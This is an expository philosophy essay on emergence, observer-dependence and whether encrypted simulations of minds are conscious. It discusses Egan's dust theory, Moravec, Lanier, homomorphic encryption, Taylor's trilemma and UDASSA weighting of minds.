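When a computer runs the instruction *c* = *a* + *b*, the value of *c* depends on the values of *a* and *b* and not on what any particular electron is doing. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, look for the same independence in nature. They call a large-scale process *informationally closed* if its own past predicts its future as well as the complete details would. If *X* is the detailed process and *Z* the large-scale one, this means that

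*I*(past of *Z*; future of *Z*) = *I*(past of *X*; future of *Z*),

where *I* is the amount of information that one thing gives about the other.

Comparing two abstract machines can show where a process falls short. One groups the past histories of *Z* that lead to the same predictions about *Z*, and the other groups the past histories of *X* that lead to the same predictions about *Z*. If the second machine requires distinctions that the first cannot make, some detail in *X* that *Z* leaves out affects the large-scale future.

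Applying this test requires specifying *X* and a grouping to test, but not choosing weights for an experiment or interpreting the states. The test is not very selective. In the eight-state system, any grouping of the first seven states passes if the eighth stays separate, because all seven have the same probabilities for what happens next. There are 877 such groupings, including the original description. Grouping all eight together also passes, because a system with only one state is perfectly predictable.

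Rosas and colleagues welcome this variety. They arrange a system's closed levels in a hierarchy and treat it as a map of which computations take place at which scale. Hoel objects that closure shows only that a description is valid, not that it adds anything to the causes already at work at lower levels. The one-state description clearly adds nothing to them.

Closure still matters for a practical reason. It is almost impossible to change the momentum of one chosen molecule in a glass of water, but easy to warm the whole glass. An organism that can act only on large-scale quantities needs them to have dependable effects on one another. Closure can also end. The ordinary description of argon is enough to predict its own future until someone puts a whifnium piston in the box, after which the proportions of A1 and A2 affect the volume.

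### Patterns that the system uses

A closed large-scale process might still matter only to the scientist studying it. Crutchfield gives this as his reason for distinguishing ordinary pattern formation from what he calls *intrinsic emergence*. In pattern formation, an outside observer recognises a spiral or a vortex, much as a receiver with a codebook recognises a signal. The Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, for example, is a chemical mixture that oscillates and can form spiral waves. Scientists at first denied that it had patterns, and its behaviour stayed the same after they changed their minds.

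In intrinsic emergence, the system itself uses the pattern. Traders in a market produce a price that none of them sets, and each then uses it to decide what to buy and make. The price would affect the market even if no economist studied it. Crutchfield describes the observer as now inside the system, as a part of it that can process information and use the pattern.

This resembles Millikan's theory, in which the beavers that respond to a tail slap help to fix what it means. It also gives a good reason to think that some scales matter more than others within a system. But it doesn't settle where the system ends. Nothing in a sealed box of gas uses the pressure, whereas a steam engine has a piston that responds to it and a governor that uses the resulting speed to control the steam. Whether the pressure counts as intrinsically emergent may therefore depend on whether the system is the gas or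 the engine. Crutchfield's requirement that the pattern support further information processing would probably rule out the piston alone, but it is less clear whether it would rule out the governor.

### Does complexity always need an observer?

The mathematician Russell Standish thinks complexity always depends on an observer. In *The importance of the observer in science* (2005), he measures an object's complexity by how few of all possible descriptions an observer would count as equivalent to its own. A random string of letters has a high description length, but most readers would treat it as equivalent to countless other random strings, so for them it is very simple by this measure.

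Standish applies the same idea to gases. Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time, but under the second law of thermodynamics, entropy tends to rise. He argues that this one-way behaviour does not follow from the laws of motion alone and appears only once someone groups microstates by temperature and density. He says the same about gliders, since they are not part of the rule for cells.

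The rule determines where a glider goes whether or not anyone tracks it. Standish's position is milder than it first sounds, because he expects there to be a natural choice of observer wherever complexity is a useful idea, and he thinks it would be a mistake to call the second law an illusion.

*Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) tries to specify what the observer contributes by modelling the observer as a system that can compute and has a formal theory. It proves that, under its definition of emergence, whether a system's future behaviour looks emergent depends only on the observer's theory, not on differences in language, measurement or processing. It also defines a kind of emergence that becomes independent of the observer in the long run.

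*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) lists three things that vary between observers: how fine a difference they can detect, how much of the system they include, and what they know about its inner workings. Two people watching the same swarm at the same moment can therefore disagree about whether anything has emerged. The first two are matters of scale, but observers can be wrong about the inner workings. If one robot is secretly leading the rest, an observer who thinks the formation arose without a leader is mistaken.

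*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) makes emergence relative to a chosen grouping of states and treats Hoel's original theory as a special case. It calls for a large-scale description with two small errors, one in reproducing the system's dynamics and the other in recovering the details that each large-scale state summarises. Hoel's two-state description reproduces the dynamics perfectly but recovers the details poorly, because it doesn't indicate which of the seven states the system is in.

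## An encrypted mind that no one can read

Physicists can choose how to divide up the states of a gas, but whether a computer is in pain should not depend on a choice like that. If some computations are conscious, does their experience require that somebody could decode them? Three writers considered this question in the 1990s, using cases where no practical decoder exists, and each reached a different conclusion.

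### Minds in dust, rocks and meteor showers

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham runs a Copy of himself, a computer simulation of his brain and body, and has the computer calculate some of the Copy's states out of order. The Copy notices nothing unusual. This suggests the *dust theory*. If the order and place of a mind's states make no difference, then states scattered at random through space and time, like specks of dust, also make up a mind whenever they would fit together into one.

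Egan says in *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers' questions, that he takes the idea "not very seriously". He admits that Durham's experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's starting state determines what it will remember at the end, but he has not heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. Some readers object that the states of a mind must cause one another. Egan answers that, on the dust theory, causation is nothing more than correlations between states. His own objection is that we observe uniform physical laws. If every arrangement of dust that contained observers were real, billions of times more arrangements would surround them with chaos than with uniform laws. This argument counts every arrangement equally, which some later proposals do not.

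The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, accepts a conclusion much like the dust theory. Programmers keep a weather simulation's data in a readable form because they want to see the results. Moravec thinks a simulation with conscious inhabitants can store its data in any form, because no one outside needs to read it. He sees no obvious point at which a decoding becomes too complicated to count, since one that is impractical today may become practical later. He therefore allows every mathematically possible decoding, including huge lookup tables, and accepts that some of them reveal minds in the jostling atoms of a rock.

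He concludes that all possible worlds are equally real to their inhabitants, and that a simulation only gives outsiders a view of one. He calls the moral implications scary. In his view, suffering exists whether or not anyone simulates it, so someone who runs a sealed simulation of people in agony is not necessarily more wicked than a novelist with unhappy characters.

Moravec (1999) adds a more persuasive story in *Existence as Ascription*. An experimenter builds an artificial mind in a virtual world, along with a translating box to talk to it. On the way home he is killed and the box is destroyed, but the computer keeps running. Years later, someone finds his notes and builds a new box, and the mind describes its life in the meantime. Moravec says the mind had been its own observer all along. One can agree with this and still reject the claim that rocks contain minds. The second box only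 translates what the computer has worked out, whereas a lookup table for a rock would have to contain the mind's whole history.

In *You Can't Argue with a Zombie* (1995), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier uses a similar case to argue for the opposite conclusion. He imagines measuring the paths of a meteor shower to get a string of numbers. A computer program is also a string of numbers, and what it does depends on the computer that reads it. With enough searching and luck, someone could find a computer, Ralph, that reads the meteor shower as a program equivalent to your brain. A longer search could find a Ralph for which the shower also contains an emulation of Ralph, called Fred. Lanier thinks no measurement could then show whether Ralph or Fred was the real computer. Turning Ralph off has no effect on the meteors, so if the shower is conscious with Ralph, it should also be conscious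 when Ralph is only hypothetical.

Lanier treats this as a reductio and concludes that computers and information exist only through human interpretation, which is close to the mapmaker argument. But Ralph's design would have to supply nearly everything about the brain that the meteors lack, just as the labels on a waterfall have to supply the chess moves. Lanier and Moravec both treat such a decoder as no different in principle from a short one. Encryption is a case where the decoder is short but nobody can find it.

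### Computing on hidden numbers

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. When someone decrypts the result, they get what the same computation would have produced from the original data. Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, describe a toy version. The key is a prime number *p*. To encrypt a number *x*, add any multiple of *p*:

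*c* = *x* + *pq*.

To decrypt *c*, divide by *p* and take the remainder. With the key 101, it works like this:

| | First number | Second number | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| Encrypted | 4 + 3 × 101 = 307 | 5 + 8 × 101 = 813 | 1,120 | 249,591 |
| Remainder after dividing by 101 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 |

A person can add or multiply 307 and 813 without knowing the key or that the numbers stand for 4 and 5. The method works as long as the true answer is smaller than the key. It extends to programs because any computation with a fixed number of steps can be built from three operations on 0s and 1s: AND, which is *xy*; NOT, which is 1 − *x*; and OR, which is 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*).

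The toy scheme is not secure, because an attacker with two encryptions of zero, such as 303 and 808, could find the key by computing their largest common factor. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry published the first scheme that seemed secure and allowed arbitrary computations. Schemes like his add a small random error to each encrypted number and reduce the errors when they build up. Aaronson, in *My long, complexity-theoretic journey*, reported at the time that nobody knew how to break Gentry's scheme, even with a quantum computer.

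The encrypted data could be the state of a simulated brain, together with everything it sees and hears. The computer would store this only as random-looking numbers. These schemes usually hide the data but not the program, so an onlooker might recognise a simulation of neurons but couldn't tell whether the person was happy or in agony. To hide even the fact that it was a brain, someone could encrypt the program too and run it on an encrypted general-purpose computer.

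### Why this is not the rock again

Each step of the original program has a counterpart in the encrypted one. If the brain's input had been different, the encrypted numbers would have changed, and the later steps would have produced the right results for that input. The encrypted computer therefore meets the counterfactual requirement, unlike the rock. It also has separate parts that affect one another as the program requires.

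The decoder is also short. A computer can generate a key from a random 256-bit seed, and one decryption program then works for every moment of the simulated person's life. A reader of *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* suggested using a ratio to distinguish the encrypted computer from a sandstorm. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that prints a record of the brain's activity when given a record of the sandstorm or computer. The denominator is the length of the shortest program that prints the brain record without that input. For a sandstorm, the ratio is probably close to 1, because the sand contributes almost nothing. For the encrypted computer, it is close to 0, because the program needs only the key and the decryption instructions.

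Finding the key would mean searching 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds, or about 10⁷⁷, and cryptographers know of no method that makes this feasible. But the key is very short compared with a lifetime of encrypted brain states, so almost certainly only one seed yields a coherent life. The physical facts therefore settle what the message is, and the only difficulty is working it out. If the message had instead been encrypted with a one-time pad that was then burnt, every message of the right length would remain possible.

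### Moving the key away

In his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Scott Aaronson imagines an encrypted simulation of your brain whose only decryption key is in another galaxy. Everyone in our galaxy would see a machine shuffling gibberish. Aaronson asks whether that machine would be producing your consciousness, a question he credits to his former student Andy Drucker.

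Jessica Taylor argues that it probably would. Writing as jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, she gets there in four main steps:

1. A digital computer can be conscious, for example when it simulates a brain.
2. It would still be conscious if it ran the simulation in encrypted form with the key beside it.
3. Moving the key one centimetre further away makes no difference. By repeating this, someone could move it a light year away.
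4. Destroying the distant key makes no difference either.

In the second step, Taylor imagines a company that uses simulated people as workers. To keep them from experiencing their work, the company encrypts them and decrypts only what they produce. The workers might even write papers about consciousness. Taylor finds it hard to believe that adding a layer of encryption would let the company get all the results of conscious work without any consciousness.

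She defends the last two steps by asking what would happen if the key came back. The company could run the workers while the key was far away and then decrypt the same papers as before. If the workers' consciousness depended on the key, it would have to disappear when someone destroyed the key and return when another person guessed it, or the guessing would have to produce it. Guessing a key has little in common with thinking the workers' thoughts, so neither option is attractive. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of Aaronson's talk, *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, argued that losing the key removes the proof that a simulated person is conscious, but not the consciousness.

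The second step is more open to doubt than Taylor suggests. When an ordinary program reaches a choice between two branches, it runs only one. An encrypted program can't determine which one to run, so it runs both and multiplies the unwanted result by an encrypted zero. Encryption therefore activates branches that would have stayed idle, like those in Bishop's and Maudlin's machines. Someone who thinks experience depends on which physical processes are active could say that this changes the relevant facts. But a simulation that updates every neuron in the same way at every moment has few branches, so the objection doesn't apply to every encrypted mind.

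Aaronson tentatively rejects the first step for ordinary computers. He suggests that a conscious system must continually turn microscopic fluctuations into large-scale records in a way nobody can reverse. A digital computer can hide such fluctuations behind stable 0s and 1s, and an encrypted one would have the further problem that the fluctuations might not be encrypted. Aaronson offers this view mainly because it would resolve many puzzles at once, and says he has no argument from first principles that convinces him.

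### Taylor's trilemma

Taylor assumes that each complete physical state of the universe goes with exactly one mental state, meaning a full account of what every mind believes. She writes *P* for the possible physical states, *M* for the mental ones and *R* for the possible states of reality as a whole, which might include more than physics. Three functions connect them:

*f*: *R* → *P*, *g*: *R* → *M*, *h*: *P* → *M*.

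Going from reality to physics and then to minds must give the same answer as going directly from reality to minds, so *h*(*f*(*r*)) = *g*(*r*) for every state *r* of reality.

If an encrypted mind without a key is conscious, no efficient procedure computes *h*. "Efficient" means taking polynomial time on the most powerful computer that physics allows, which Taylor takes to be a quantum computer. The mind might believe that there is a wall behind it, or know the answer to a very hard puzzle. Someone who knew every physical fact about the present would still have to search for the key to find this out. Taylor sums this up by saying that mind exceeds physics "epistemically". She then asks whether one could compute *g* efficiently from reality as a whole:

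| Path | Taylor's supposition | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | No procedure is efficient, even with all the facts and computing power of reality | Minds know things that nobody could efficiently work out from everything real |
| B | Reality has enough computing power, but physics does not | Something more powerful than a quantum computer underlies the physical world |
| C | A quantum computer is enough if it has all the facts about reality | Reality contains information that physics leaves out, perhaps about large-scale patterns |

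Taylor illustrates path B with creatures living in the Game of Life. We could use a quantum computer to break codes they found unbreakable, because their world would be running inside ours, which has more computing power. Paths B and C both contradict strict physicalism. Taylor finds path A the least intuitive, because producing the experience seems to require some hard computation, and there is nowhere for it to take place. She is unsure what to conclude, but tentatively thinks either B or C is right.

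J Bostock, commenting on the post, found path A the most intuitive and saw no reason why knowing a brain's physical state should let someone compute its contents efficiently. Another commenter compared the case to a rainbow. Physics fully determines how a rainbow looks to someone, even if no outsider could efficiently compute that from the positions of the particles. Taylor replied that it isn't clear whether the rainbow's appearance is hard to compute efficiently, but that if it is, the rainbow raises the same problem.

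The commenters seem to have the stronger argument. Physicalists claim that the physical facts fix the mental ones, and facts can fix an answer that nobody can find. The product of two huge primes fixes what its prime factors are, even if nobody can find them, and we do not conclude that the factors are something over and above the product. Path A also doesn't seem to require a hidden computation. The encrypted machine itself performs all the computation that produces the mind's thoughts, more slowly than an ordinary computer but not exponentially so. Translating its states into a form that outsiders can read is hard, but the mind doesn't need the translation, as in Moravec's story of the translating box.

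### Reading someone else's mail

The physicist Daniel Gottesman devised a case that illustrates the gap between inside and outside. Aaronson describes it in a 2022 blog post, *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*. Alice has some encrypted emails. She has the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, but not the secret key for decrypting. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the simulation with the public key and has it read the emails. If the simulation is conscious, Alice now sees the messages in plain text. But she can't tell anyone outside what they say unless someone spends an exponential amount of time breaking the encryption.

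Aaronson doubts that many people would say Alice had broken the encryption. He thinks the remaining question is which physical systems count as Alice, so it belongs to the philosophy of mind.

Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on the post, denied that Alice would experience anything inside the encrypted computation unless she knew the secret key or could work it out. On Kosoy's theory, the universe runs a program only if its physical history would have been different had the program given different outputs. Whether it would have been different depends on a model that represents Alice's own knowledge of physics and mathematics. Alice cannot predict how her possible choices would affect the encrypted numbers, so in her model they are more or less random and the program is not running. This gives a definite answer to Taylor's argument, but it is odd for Alice's ability to see anything to depend on whether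 she has memorised the key, since the machine does the same things either way.

### One ciphertext, two experiences

Wegloop and Vach use encryption to argue that no computer program can reproduce a person's conscious experience. With the keys 3 and 5, a single encrypted number can stand for two different bits:

| Encrypted number | Bit with key 3 | Bit with key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
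| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

For any two messages of the same length, one can use this list to construct a file that decrypts to either, depending on the key. Suppose a program simulates a person watching a screen. The file decrypts with one key to a video of someone asking the person's name, and with the other to a video of a cat playing with yarn. The encrypted program does not depend on the key, so a single run gives the right response to both videos. Wegloop and Vach argue that if a simulation always has the experience its behaviour suggests, this run must be both the experience of hearing the question and the quite different experience of watching the cat, which they consider a contradiction.

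The same file might come from encrypting a video or from a random number generator. If it were randomly generated, nothing would determine which experience it produced, even if one holds that an encrypted file's experience depends on the original video. Wegloop and Vach conclude that nobody could deliberately simulate a particular experience in that case either.

A better answer, which they also discuss, is that the run produces both experiences. Multiplying 10 by 16 gives 160, which leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 3 and 0 after division by 5. The machine has therefore worked out 1 AND 1 and also 0 AND 1. Every operation computes two results in this way, and Wegloop and Vach note that the program could hold two video calls at once. This involves no contradiction, because there would be two people on two calls.

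They reject this answer because they think it implies that far too many minds exist. In their example, someone picks out features of the grains in a shaking box of sand so that the initial values match a program's input and the later values match its output. But if the output has *n* bits, a given choice of features has only about a 1 in 2*ⁿ* chance of matching it. Specifying a choice that works therefore takes about *n* bits, as many as writing out the output itself. The keys 3 and 5 take only a few bits, however long the video is. A limit on the decoder's length would therefore keep both callers and exclude the sand.

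### Giving each mind a weight

Some writers let interpretations count to different degrees instead of drawing a sharp line. Brian Tomasik does this in *How to Interpret a Physical System as a Mind*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. He thinks consciousness is something we attribute to physical systems, not a basic feature of the universe. When several interpretations fit a system, he suggests weighing them by their simplicity, their reliability, and how well they cover what would have happened in other circumstances, among other factors. An encrypted brain would do well on all of these except perhaps simplicity.

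A more exact proposal, known as UDASSA, grew out of discussions on an internet mailing list that the computer engineer Wei Dai started in 1998. It was meant to tell observers what they should expect to find themselves experiencing. Each experience gets the weight

2^(−*L*),

where *L* is the length in bits of the shortest program that picks it out. The program has to generate the world, locate the right part of it and decode the experience. If no complete program is the beginning of another, all such weights add up to at most 1, so even infinitely many far-fetched decodings cannot swamp the rest. A mind in a rock does get a weight, but one of around 2^(−1,000,000) if its decoder has to contain a million bits of the mind's history.

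This also offers an answer to Egan's problem about chaos, since orderly worlds have shorter programs. Moravec (1999) suggested in a message to the same list, *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes*, that we are most likely to find ourselves in universes that need the least initial information. In *Algorithmic Idealism*, the physicist Markus Mueller (2026) likewise starts from what an observer should expect to experience next rather than from what the world contains.

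If two minds have the same experiences but the program that picks out the second is 10 bits longer, the first has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the second. A 256-bit key would reduce an encrypted mind's weight by a factor of about 10⁷⁷. A participant in the LessWrong discussion concluded that an encrypted mind is conscious but that its weight falls exponentially with the size of the key.

The penalty for encryption can be smaller than the length of the key, though, because description length ignores running time. A program does not have to contain the key if it can find it by trying every possibility and testing each guess against the public key. If the instructions for this search are 100 bits long, the penalty is never more than 100 bits, however long the key. Counting running time as well could restore the full penalty. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed adding the logarithm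 of a program's running time to its length, so a search through 2²⁵⁶ keys would add about 256 bits.

A program could also copy the key from a piece of paper in the world it has generated. Specifying the paper's location might take fewer bits than specifying the key, in which case writing the key down would increase the mind's weight. Burning the paper afterwards would make less difference, because the program also generates the past and could copy the key from there. So UDASSA largely supports Taylor's claim that destroying a key does not matter, but it makes the mind's weight depend on whether anyone ever wrote the key down.

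### Can ten bits matter morally?

These weights depend on the programming language. If two languages can differ by up to 100 bits in the length of any program, a mind with a 10-bit advantage in one could have a 190-bit disadvantage in the other. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, so the factor of 1,024 has no significance until someone has chosen a language. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2018) thinks the only promising way to limit the mappings between physical systems and computations is to describe the physical states in a truly fundamental language. This might fix the format of the decoder's input, but we would also need a standard format for the experiences it outputs. The reader who proposed the sandstorm test had a similar worry. A program can only turn one encoding into another, and that reader did not see how to tell which encoding is the plain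 one without relying on a sentient being.

UDASSA began as a theory of what to expect, so using its weights in ethics is a further step. This has some appeal because it would keep the total finite and stop imaginary minds in rocks from outweighing everyone else. But if moral importance followed these weights exactly, sparing the first of our two minds one minute of pain would be as good as sparing the second 17 hours. If two people had identical toothaches, the one who was easier to locate, perhaps because she lived next to a landmark, would matter more. The LessWrong participant accepted something similar for computers, holding that a larger computer contains more consciousness than a smaller one running the same program because it takes fewer bits to find.

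Encryption makes the result harder to accept. If the 256-bit penalty applied, a torturer could make his simulated victims' suffering count for almost nothing by encrypting the simulation, although their thoughts and feelings would stay the same. A defender might say that a low weight means there is less of the experience, even though the pain is just as intense. But what "less" could mean for the victim is unclear, since the victim's day would contain the same number of painful minutes.

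The sandstorm ratio handles the encrypted mind much better. If the shortest description of a simulated life took a trillion bits, a 256-bit key would add practically nothing to the ratio, so the encrypted person would count for nearly as much as the unencrypted one. The mind in the rock would still count for almost nothing, because its decoder has to contain nearly the whole life. Switching to a programming language that added a few hundred bits would hardly matter either. But unlike UDASSA, the ratio does not keep the total finite, and it leaves open how much a mind should count if its decoder has to supply half of it.
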